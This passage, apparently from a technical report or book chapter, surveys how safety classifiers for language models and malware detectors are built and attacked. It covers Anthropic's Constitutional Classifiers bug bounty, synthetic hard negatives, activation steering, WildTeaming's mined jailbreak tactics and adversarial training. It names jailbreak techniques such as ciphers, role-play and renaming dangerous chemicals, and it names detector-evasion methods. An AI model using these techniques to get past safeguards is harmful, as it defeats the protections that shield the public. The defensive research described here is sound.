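The input classifier seems to have provided most of the protection. When the researchers replayed a sample of the participants' prompts, 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Only 16% succeeded even against an unguarded model, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the safeguards.

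Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much the safeguards would set back a weapon-maker. In their simple model, a project has many steps and all of them must succeed. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of success at a step, and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. They assumed that an attacker would get full detail 60% of the time, based on the best participant, and half detail otherwise. The chance of success at each step is then

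0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

An attacker's chance of completing 50 steps is about 8% with an unguarded model (0.95⁵⁰) and about 0.0002% with the safeguards (0.77⁵⁰). These figures are the researchers' illustration and depend heavily on assuming that a single failure ends the project. If the attacker could make two independent attempts at each step, the chance of success per step with the safeguards would rise from 77% to about 95% (1 − 0.23²), about the same as one attempt with the unguarded model.

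### A usable version and its tests

The second version had a narrower constitution, covering only chemical weapons. It used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with more training data, more transformations and a much longer list of harmless categories.

To test the classifiers, the researchers combined tricks from published jailbreaks with ones their own testers had invented. They held out 5,681 attempts built from tricks and transformations absent from the training data. Claude alone blocked 14% of these, and Claude with the classifiers blocked over 95%. No single transformation got answers to all ten test questions. But every attempt was a disguised version of one of those ten questions, so the test shows how the classifiers handle new disguises and gives very little evidence about new kinds of harmful request.

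Three further experiments measured recall at a fixed false positive rate. Recall rose consistently with model size across the five sizes tested, and larger input classifiers lost less recall when the disguises were new. More training data also raised recall substantially. Adding transformations generally helped too, in an experiment that used a quarter of the usual data.

Output classifiers did better on the new disguises than on the familiar ones. A disguise changes the question more than the answer, so the answers were not really new to the classifiers. The researchers also suspect that heavily disguised questions led the model to write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

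The new classifiers raised far fewer false alarms than the prototype. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. Comparing that increase with the prototype's 44% exaggerates the progress because the new constitution covered less. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, which is still a very large improvement. Running the chemical-weapons classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed for each answer.

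False alarms were more common for people asking about chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry queries from real users, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26% of the much harder, graduate-level ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same recall, so some of the errors probably occurred because the small model did not understand advanced chemistry.

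In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week and asked people to get answers to eight questions. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

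Testing on the 5,681 held-out attempts had not revealed that a universal jailbreak existed. The researchers had also trained the input classifier to block users who tried to set up a code, so training on examples of a type of attack was not enough to stop it reliably. Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained the classifiers.

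### Harmless categories and hard negatives

Training on examples of harmless chemistry helps a classifier catch attacks as well as reduce false alarms. Suppose an operator can block at most 0.5% of harmless traffic. If the classifier gives high scores to questions about baking soda, the operator has to raise the threshold so that few of them are blocked, and attacks with middling scores get through. Once the classifier has learnt to score the baking soda questions low, the operator can lower the threshold and catch those attacks.

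Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the examples that came from the harmless categories while keeping the contractors' ordinary text. They found that including the harmless categories improved recall at a fixed false positive rate by over 40%. These categories fell into three groups:

- harmless chemistry, such as how soap works
- harmless requests about other subjects, such as gardening advice
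- harmful requests about other subjects, such as counterfeiting money

This classifier is meant to find only chemical weapons, and without the last group it could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal. Leaving out any one group made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

The researchers changed several things between the prototype and the second version, so it is unclear how much of the fall in refusals came from the harmless categories. In early experiments, they did reduce false positives by identifying what one version wrongly refused, adding categories to cover it, and retraining. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes safeguards for AI agents, uses a similar mixture, with up to three harmless examples for each harmful one.

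For the harmful request "How can I burn down a warehouse and make it look like an accident?", a good hard negative, or harmless lookalike, is "How do investigators tell whether a warehouse fire was an accident?" The two share a subject and most of their vocabulary, so the classifier has to learn to separate them by what the person wants to do rather than by words like "burn" or "fire".

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a publicly available input classifier, describes how to generate such pairs systematically. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful subcategory lists the legitimate uses most easily confused with it. For arson, these include fire investigation and fire-science education. The generator writes each harmful request together with its harmless counterpart. Of the 1.26 million examples in the final data, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary,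 and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

On seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. These scores are for the whole method, so they do not show how much the pairs contributed. A 4.3% false positive rate would be far too high where attacks are rare. With 100 attacks per million messages, only about one flag in 500 would be correct. The false positive rate may be lower on ordinary traffic, where harmless requests are probably easier to classify than those in the benchmarks.

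In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of hard negatives more directly, using images. They had an image-editing model change only the unsafe part of real unsafe pictures, for example by removing a weapon. A second model answered yes-or-no questions about each result to check that the edit had worked and that nothing else had changed. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and people then rejected 23% of the rest, leaving 1,510 pairs.

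They then trained small classifiers on 2 to 32 examples per class, with and without the edited safe pictures, and tested them on other images from the original collection. Adding the edited pictures improved both F1 and ROC-AUC. Some of the gain may have come from having more training examples, and a classifier with a million examples might gain less. The result is still encouraging for a builder with only a handful of real attacks. Editing unsafe pictures to make them safe also avoids creating new harmful material.

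Hard negatives can resemble harmful examples too closely to be useful. For the prototype's training data, Sharma and colleagues had a model invent new jailbreaks and harmless queries to accompany them. They left this material out of the second version because many of the "harmless" queries were so close to the forbidden categories that the labels became unreliable. When the constitution is vague about where a boundary lies, generating more examples near it mostly adds label noise.

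### Steering a model towards the harm

A builder can also make a model produce harmful text by changing its internal state. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed change to them:

*h* ← *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is a direction that corresponds to some trait, and *λ* sets the strength. In the simplest method, *v* is the average difference between the activations for texts that show the trait and texts that don't.

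In May 2026 Deshpande and colleagues tested whether steered text makes good training data. They used four public data sets of faulty text, covering made-up facts, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), claims that a source document does not support, and toxic language. In each set they replaced the real faulty examples with text from a steered model and kept the real faultless ones, then trained a detector on this mix and tested it on real examples. For comparison, they trained other detectors on the original data and on text from a model prompted to misbehave. The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

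| Fault | Real examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up facts | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

Training on real examples worked best every time, by a wide margin for sycophancy and unsupported claims. The detectors trained on synthetic examples may have learned to recognize synthetic text rather than faults, because all their faulty examples were synthetic and all their faultless ones were real. HaloGuard tries to prevent this by having the generator copy the tone and length of real prompts for both members of a pair.

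Steering beat prompting in 41 of 136 configurations. Steering every layer of the model (each layer is one stage of its processing) beat prompting in 29 of 112 configurations. Steering a single layer, which the researchers tested only for unsupported claims, beat prompting in 12 of 24.

The table makes steering look better than it is, because it compares the best of at least 28 steering configurations with a single prompted one. A builder would have to choose a configuration using separate validation data. For made-up facts, the configuration with the best validation score did slightly worse than prompting on the final test. For sycophancy and unsupported claims, steering would still have beaten prompting. Steering also used 228 real faulty examples per trait to find the direction and tune the strength, which is more than many builders have.

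Detector performance depended heavily on the strength of the steering. With one method, raising *λ* from 0.4 to 1.0 cut the ROC-AUC for made-up facts from 0.988 to 0.645. Stronger steering generally made the trait more obvious, but it also made the text less coherent and more repetitive. The researchers measured repetition by how much a set of outputs shrank under file compression, which finds repeated phrases. Variety fell as steering grew stronger in seven of the eight combinations of model and trait. For sycophancy and unsupported claims, the configurations that showed the trait most clearly tended to produce worse detectors, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.57.

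Generated examples labelled harmful must actually be harmful. All the examples must be coherent enough to resemble something a person or model would write. They must also be varied, because a detector trained on a thousand versions of one example learns little more than that example.

Deshpande and colleagues suggest scoring each of these from 0 to 1 and taking the harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of only 0.25. The combined score correlated only modestly with detector performance in the main experiment, but more strongly (0.62 to 0.65) in the 24 single-layer configurations. The score may help a builder discard poor data with little effort, but it can't replace a test on real examples.

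The same demands apply when a builder generates examples by prompting. Sharma and colleagues filtered out refusals and off-topic text to keep the data on target, and used many categories and transformations to keep it varied. These goals can conflict, since a query transformed three times may no longer be a harmful request. The researchers recommend checking that each generated jailbreak gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, because training on poor attacks can make a classifier worse.

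### Giving a model the rules directly

If a language model can write examples from a constitution, it can presumably also use the constitution to judge messages directly. The builder then needs no training set and can change the rules by editing a document.

Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier in three ways: with instructions only, with instructions to reason step by step, and with 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers used a smaller model, yet they blocked more jailbreaks than any of the prompted versions, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. Putting more examples in the prompt helped, but it made every classification longer and still did not match the trained classifiers. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at following complicated instructions.

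Since then, several developers have trained models to read policies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, which reason about whether a piece of content breaks a policy that the developer supplies. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, OpenAI recommends them when a harm is new or changing, when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier, or when explaining a decision matters more than speed. Developers can also share policies easily. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released ready-made policies on teenage safety that developers can give to the models as prompts.

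OpenAI's technical report *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that its policy-reading models can be slow and expensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform them. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time on an internal test with multiple policies, slightly more often than GPT-5 at 43.2%. For rare attacks, the most relevant comparison is with a classifier trained on tens of thousands of synthetic examples, whose labels may be less reliable.

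In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) trained an open model to find sensitive or malicious documents, such as files containing passwords or medical records. About half of the 78,358 training examples were synthetic, and another 8% were generated hard negatives and similar boundary cases. On a synthetic test set, the trained model wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe documents, while four commercial models given the same written categories wrongly flagged between 22.4% and 63.2%.

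The gap was smaller on 500 documents from public sources, where the trained model put 93.8% in the right category and the best commercial model 86.4%. On medical transcripts, which the training data did not include, the trained model scored 82%, while the commercial models and the same model without the training all scored 100%. The trained model labeled the other transcripts as personal information, so it would still have flagged them, but the training had made it worse at distinguishing the two categories.

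A model may also accept a policy as input without following it. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard-Gen, a popular safety classifier, accepts one but keeps its own fixed categories. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for this by changing the policy for the same image so that the correct answer flips. One existing safeguard scored 62.5 on one group of policies and 39.5 on another with unfamiliar definitions. Helbling and colleagues gave vision-language models a written policy along with their image pairs, and none classified more than 76% of the images correctly. The most common mistake was calling both images in a pair safe.

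Many policy-reading models learn to read policies from generated data. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a model trained partly on synthetic policies and conversations. The model in *SingGuard* (2026) trains on the same content under different policies, with the label changing to match the policy. These examples are a kind of hard negative for rules. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a model with default categories that operators can later narrow or add to.

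Speed is becoming less of an obstacle to using models that read the policy directly. The model in *Jev-Guard* (2026) classified 93.7% of 7,033 cases correctly, taking an average of 58 milliseconds per case, or 240 milliseconds when it also had to find the relevant policy. An operator facing a new harm could therefore start with a policy-reading model on the first day, then generate examples and train a dedicated classifier if the first model misses too much or costs too much. Both methods need a well-written rule, because a policy-reading model applies the rule as written and a generator copies the rule's mistakes into the labels.

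## Generating adversarial examples that real attackers could make

A classifier learns little from examples it already gets right, and many examples generated from rules are of that kind. Adversarial training concentrates on the classifier's mistakes. The builder works in a loop:

1. Search for inputs that the current classifier gets wrong.
2. Check the true label of each one.
3. Add them to the training set and retrain.
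4. Attack the retrained classifier and start again.

In mathematical terms, the builder looks for the classifier settings *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of the average of [max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of loss(*θ*, *x*′, *y*)]

Here *y* is the correct label for the input *x*, and Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that an attacker could use. The inner step finds the altered version that the classifier handles worst, and the outer step adjusts the classifier to handle it better. The two steps have to repeat because, as Sethi and Kantardzic point out, an attacker's evasions depend on the classifier in use.

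Deciding what belongs in Δ(*x*) is the hard part. An unrestricted search returns many inputs that no attacker could use, such as a malware file that no longer runs, a payment that would never clear, or a rewritten request that is no longer harmful.

### Changing the features or changing the object

Most classifiers for malware, payments and network traffic read a list of numbers, called features, that a program extracts from the real object. Changing the numbers directly is easy, but an attacker has to change the object, and often no object has the numbers that the search came up with. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the first kind of change a feature-space attack and the second a problem-space attack. They list four conditions that a problem-space attack has to meet, illustrated here with payments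 and text:

- Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the change. A card thief can choose the amount and the merchant but can't rewrite the cardholder's past spending.
- Preserved semantics: the altered object must still do its job. The thief has to end up with something of value.
- Plausibility: the object must look normal to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive ordinary clean-up. A spelling corrector, for example, would undo an attack that relies on typing errors.

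Meeting these conditions usually changes other features as well. If *φ* is the program that extracts features, *z* the original object with features *x*, and *T* the attacker's sequence of changes, then

*φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*

where *δ* is the change the attacker wanted and *η* is the side effects. For instance, a piece of code copied into a malicious app brings along whatever other code it needs to work. The side effects may make the app look more harmless or less, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

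Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists too. A classifier that resisted every possible feature-space attack would therefore resist every problem-space attack, but training on a sample of feature-space attacks does not ensure this. The existence of a feature-space attack guarantees that a problem-space attack exists if the attacker can produce every allowed feature change by making some valid change to the object. Attackers can roughly do this with images, where they can set each pixel separately, but not with software.

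They also showed that realistic attacks on Android malware detectors are practical. Their program copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones without affecting what the malware did. It typically took a few minutes per app, and every altered app it managed to build got past the detector. It also evaded a version of the detector that other researchers had hardened against feature-space attacks. The hardening had reduced the share of unaltered malware the detector caught from 90% to 69%.

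### Cheap examples compared with realistic ones

Realistic adversarial examples take more resources to make, so it would be useful if builders could train classifiers on unrealistic ones instead. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on three tasks. For each task, they trained some classifiers on unrealistic examples and others on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked all of them with realistic examples.

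For text classification, the faster method altered individual characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", and took 0.15 seconds per example. The realistic method, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms and took 0.7 seconds. A proofreading program filtered out 87% of the successful character attacks but only 7% of TextFooler's.

The botnet task was to recognise traffic from networks of hijacked computers. PGD (projected gradient descent) nudged the features in whichever direction most reduced the detector's estimate that the traffic was malicious. None of its examples were consistent with the rules of network traffic, for instance that sending more packets means sending more bytes. FENCE produced realistic examples by adjusting related features together, but took about eight times as long as PGD.

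For Windows malware, the realistic method was AIMED, which altered real files, ran each one in an isolated environment to check that it still worked, and kept the most evasive. AIMED took an average of 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD. At those speeds, generating the 1,500 training examples would take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD.

The table gives the percentage of realistic attacks that each classifier still labelled correctly.

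| Task and data | No adversarial training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text: film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Text: news topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

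Training on adversarial examples that take little compute to generate worked perfectly for botnet detection, helped a little with text and did almost nothing for malware. For botnets, these examples were arguably the better choice because training on them hurt performance on ordinary traffic less. On the Virut data, the detector's ROC-AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 after training on PGD examples, which take less compute, and to 0.72 after training on FENCE examples.

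Dyrmishi and colleagues quadrupled the number of easy-to-generate examples for text and for malware, and the classifiers stayed about as vulnerable as before. They conclude that if such examples don't help in a small trial, more of them won't help either.

Examples that satisfied written constraints weren't enough either. For malware, the researchers also tried MoEvA2, which searches for feature changes that satisfy rules about the file format. All its examples satisfied the rules, and each took 36 seconds to generate, nearly as long as an AIMED example. The classifier trained on them caught 75.8% of the AIMED attacks, slightly fewer than a classifier with no adversarial training.

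To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the changes that the unrealistic and realistic methods made to each example, and which features they changed. The directions were similar for text and botnets, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For malware, the average was 0.39. They measured size relative to the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker was aiming for. On this scale, AIMED's changes averaged 42, while those of the unrealistic methods averaged 0.02 or less.

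Direction and size can't fully explain the results, because they matched about as well for text as for botnets, yet the unrealistic examples helped much less with text. The realistic text attacks were spread over a wider region that the character attacks never reached. With botnets, FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD on two of the three data sets, but both methods relied mostly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. Once a detector has learnt not to rely on that feature, both attacks probably fail. The detectors may therefore have scored 100% more because FENCE is narrow than because they had become strong. Dyrmishi and colleagues also worked out their conditions after seeing the results, and three tasks are too few to test them.

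### Malware detection since 2022

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared two realistic methods, the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues and its own attack, also called REPLICANT, which used reinforcement learning to choose which pieces of harmless code to add. Both attacks drew on the same pieces, so only the search differed. Training a detector on REPLICANT's examples kept the success rate of both attacks below 17%. Training on the older attack's examples left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Realistic examples can therefore still give poor protection if they come from a weak search.

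The protection also shrank when the attacker could use pieces of code that the defender had not trained on. When the researchers retrained a hardened detector on newly labelled apps, it got better at recognising current malware but lost some of its resistance to attack. They had to include adversarial examples in the updates to keep both the improved detection and the resistance.

Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, argues for using unrealistic examples when a malware family is so new that only a handful of files exist. Searching for evasions requires a detector that already recognises the family reasonably well, and nobody has one yet. Rullo's method takes a detector's internal representations of harmless files and shifts them in the directions that distinguish malware, producing points that don't correspond to any actual file. In Rullo's experiments, training on these points improved detection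 of unseen variants and of adversarial malware. This fits with the botnet result, since easily generated examples seem to be useful when they are shifted in the right direction.

Some researchers now test the two kinds of attack separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android detectors with one track for attacks that change the extracted features and another for attacks that change the app itself. The organisers score a detector's robustness only if its false positive rate is at most 1%, so an entrant can't win by flagging everything.

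*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes choosing features so that an attacker's changes can't help a file evade detection. Malware authors often disguise a file by adding useless material to it, which doesn't work if additions can never lower the detector's score. This approach seems hard to apply to text, because added context sometimes does make a request harmless.

### Three sources of attacks on language models

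Builders of language-model safeguards get attacks from red teaming, in which people or programs look for a safeguard's weaknesses by trying to defeat it with its owner's permission. In automated red teaming, one model writes an attack, another judges whether it worked, and the first tries again. This takes little effort but tends to produce variations on whatever worked first. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* (2026) also describes trial and error by an attacking model as producing only a narrow range of successful attacks.

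People are more inventive but slow. In the bug bounty for the first Constitutional Classifiers, participants submitted about one report for every 42 hours of work.

A third source is the tactics that ordinary users have already tried. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected these from two public sets of chatbot conversations. The researchers kept about 17,000 prompts that an automated moderator had flagged and that got a harmful answer from a lightly trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics, such as wrapping a request in a joke or a disclaimer. GPT-4 then searched the rest for both these and new tactics. It found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics.

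By comparison, 400 attacks from PAIR, a leading automated method, contained 162 tactics, and 500 prompts from a popular safety-training set contained 66. These totals exaggerate the advantage of real users because the user sample was about forty times as large as PAIR's. PAIR's attacks contained slightly more distinct tactics per prompt, though that measure favors small samples because tactics repeat more as a sample grows.

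A fairer comparison is how many different attacks each method can find with the same effort. WildTeaming combines several user tactics at random and has a language model rewrite a harmful request using them. Against GPT-4, it found at least one successful attack for 80% of test requests, and PAIR did so for 79%. Each method then got 30 tries per request, and its score was its average success rate at finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks. WildTeaming scored 60% and PAIR 45%. AutoDAN, another automated method, scored about 20% on four weaker models, the score a method would get by always finding one attack and never a second.

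The researchers used their program to build a training set of 262,000 prompts and responses. They trained a language model to refuse harmful requests rather than training a separate classifier, but the results are still informative. The table compares three versions of the model, and lower numbers are better in every column.

| Safety data used in training | Attacks that succeeded, WildTeaming's own test | Attacks that succeeded, outside human-written jailbreaks | Harmless lookalikes refused |
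| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Harmful and harmless examples | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful examples only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

The model did much worse on the outside jailbreaks than on the researchers' own test, which used the same tactics as the training data. The 14% figure is probably the better guide to how the model would handle other people's attacks. Training only on harmful examples gave the best result on WildTeaming's test, but that model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a classifier that detected both direct and disguised harmful prompts about as well as GPT-4 did at the time.

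Mined tactics also have gaps. The researchers started with conversations that a moderation program had flagged, so they would have missed any tactic that hid both the request and the answer from that program. Casual users also probably try less hard than someone with a serious plan. All three sources are therefore worth using, and researchers are starting to combine the methods. According to Help Net Security, researchers at Capital One have kept WildTeaming's crowdsourced tactics but combine them using a learning step rather than purely at random.

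### An early test on rare, serious failures

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested whether the loop could make a classifier almost never miss. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt.

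The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier with the new examples.

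Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a new failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier was therefore harder to fool, but an extra 13 minutes would hardly deter an attacker who needs only one success.

The retrained classifiers did no better than the original on ordinary story passages. In a random test set with 2,447 injurious passages, the original missed two, and the three retrained classifiers missed three, two and two. Two misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a large improvement. Showing that the miss rate had halved would take tens of thousands of injurious passages, which means labelling something like a million passages in total.

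The miss rate was low mainly because the classifiers blocked anything that scored above about 0.2%, a threshold so strict that they also rejected roughly a quarter of harmless passages. This did little harm in a story generator, which can try another sentence, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones. But a safeguard that blocked a quarter of its users' harmless requests would be unusable.

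The team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its goal. One researcher took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a grossly violent passage that the final classifier passed. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, because the team had told them to push the score as low as possible, not to describe serious injuries. The researchers had also updated the classifier only once during the final round, so contractors could reuse the same simple tricks. The researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learnt to recognise the style of the attacks instead of getting better at recognising injuries.

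Some of these problems came from the small model and the way the team ran the project, and a larger model updated more often would probably do better. The experiment is weak evidence that adversarial training can't work, but it shows that a builder could easily mistake a doubling of attack time for reliability.

### How the loop can fail

The generator may keep producing the same few attacks. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to attack their classifier, but its examples had little variety, and many were harmless passages that a classifier had wrongly flagged. Rullo notes that malware generators have a similar problem when they choose the change that works best at each step.

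Labels are another weak point, and they get less reliable as the classifier improves. Suppose a program rewrites 1,000 harmful requests, and 900 of the rewrites are still harmful. A classifier that catches 98% of those misses 18. If it also passes 90 of the 100 harmless rewrites, 108 rewrites get through and only one in six is an attack. If the classifier improves to catch 99.8% of the harmful rewrites but still passes the same 90 harmless ones, only about one in fifty is an attack. A builder who labels everything that gets through as an attack would mostly be training the classifier to flag harmless text.

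In the injury experiment, contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed were injurious, but just 46% of first-round submissions were ultimately labelled that way. For the GPT-3 paraphrases that got past the classifier, the figure was 21%. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by having people label everything, but adversarial passages were difficult even for people. Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of them, compared with 0.4% of ordinary passages. WildTeaming uses two automatic filters to discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but any bad rewrites the filters miss go into the training set.

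Correcting the errors that a search finds also gives little information about the ones it missed. The attacks that beat Ziegler's final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so those weaknesses had probably been there from the start, and three rounds of training had not removed them. Published tests often miss this problem. Rullo points out that several malware studies used the same attack to make the training and test examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues' 95.2% for Windows malware also comes from using the same attack for both. Their text experiment is more reassuring, because training on TextFooler protected the classifiers about as well against a different word-replacement method as against TextFooler itself.

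The best reply to these objections is that attackers repeat themselves too. Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, accept that adversarial training often fails against new jailbreaks, but they could explain most of these as combinations of a few skills from earlier ones. The more skills they catalogued, the better they could explain unseen attacks. Training a model on varied combinations of these skills made it substantially more resistant to unseen jailbreaks, and it still refused few harmless requests. If this holds generally, a builder can prepare for new attacks by collecting most of the skills they combine, without anticipating every attack.

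This reply seems largely right about jailbreaks, but a classifier that recognises an attack's ingredients may still fail to block it. Some of the methods that beat the classifiers in Anthropic's public demonstration were ones Anthropic had trained them to stop. Attackers also sometimes change what they do, not just how they disguise it. Rullo gives the example of ransomware that switches from encrypting files directly to encrypting them through another program. A generator that only rewrites the original ransomware would not produce this variant.

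For a builder with a limited budget, adding one new tactic probably helps more than adding another thousand rewrites of an old one. Dabas and colleagues found that covering more skills was key to defending against new attacks, and that adding more data alone was not enough. Quadrupling the number of easily generated examples did not improve Dyrmishi and colleagues' classifiers either.

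## What staged attacks taught intrusion detection

Researchers who build network intrusion detectors have been staging attacks since the 1990s. They ran working attack programs against real computers on private test networks and recorded the traffic, so most of their attacks did what a real attacker would want. The problems came mainly from the harmless traffic, the labels, and the way people divided the data for training and testing, rather than from the attacks. These problems are unusually well documented because other researchers later examined the data sets in detail.

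### A simulated air base

In 1998 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detectors on shared data. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues built a private network that imitated a small Air Force base and its connection to the internet. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, they explain why they didn't record a real network. Attacking a live network could have damaged it, and releasing the recordings would have exposed private messages. Cleaning the recordings would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web page, and inserting attacks afterwards might have left traces.

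Programs on this network simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers. They sent emails, browsed copies of popular websites, and typed commands in proportions that suited each job. Some of the emails were generated from the word-pair statistics of about 10,000 real messages. A few machines appeared as thousands on the network, and people did the tasks that were too complicated to automate.

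The team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types across seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. Each type took between a week and a month to prepare. Some followed transcripts of real Air Force intrusions, and the team wrote stealthier versions of others. Some attacks generated traffic from X-windows, a system for displaying programs remotely, so the team had harmless users generate some too, which supplied a kind of hard negative.

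Six research groups ran their detectors on the test data without knowing where the attacks were. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught 63% to 93% of the attacks whose types had appeared in training. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two categories: those that crash or overload a machine, and those that give an outsider access to one.

The laboratory repeated the exercise in 1999 with eight participating sites. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes more than 200 attacks of 58 types, some against Windows machines. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, two of the three training weeks contained no attacks so that developers could train anomaly detectors. These detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures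 from it.

The organisers of KDD Cup 99, a machine-learning competition, turned the 1998 network data into a table of connections, which let anyone with a classifier work on intrusion detection without handling raw traffic. *Network Intrusion Detection* notes that researchers used the table widely. The table inherited the simulation's faults and added others. In 2009 Tavallaee and colleagues found that about three-quarters of its records were duplicates, which rewards a classifier for recognising the most repeated attacks. A cleaned version, NSL-KDD, fixed some of the problems.

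### Harmless traffic that was too clean

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh pointed out that the laboratory had published no evidence that its harmless traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. False alarms come from harmless traffic, so the false-alarm half of every reported result depended on this similarity. Real networks are full of "crud", the specialists' term for things like malformed packets (packets are the small units in which a network carries data) and sudden floods from badly written software. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it.

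There was also very little traffic. On four days that McHugh sampled, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a system that raised ten on the busiest of those days would raise about a hundred a day in that building. Lippmann and colleagues themselves considered a system almost unusable if it raised hundreds of false alarms a day.

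The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. The laboratory included 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine but only 64 probes, which look for weak points, although probes were by far the most common attack in practice. Nearly all the other attacks targeted a handful of machines, so a participant who noticed could have ignored the rest of the network and cut false alarms without getting better at detecting attacks. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this or show that any of these faults had changed the results, but did object that the laboratory had run no pilot study to rule out such an effect.

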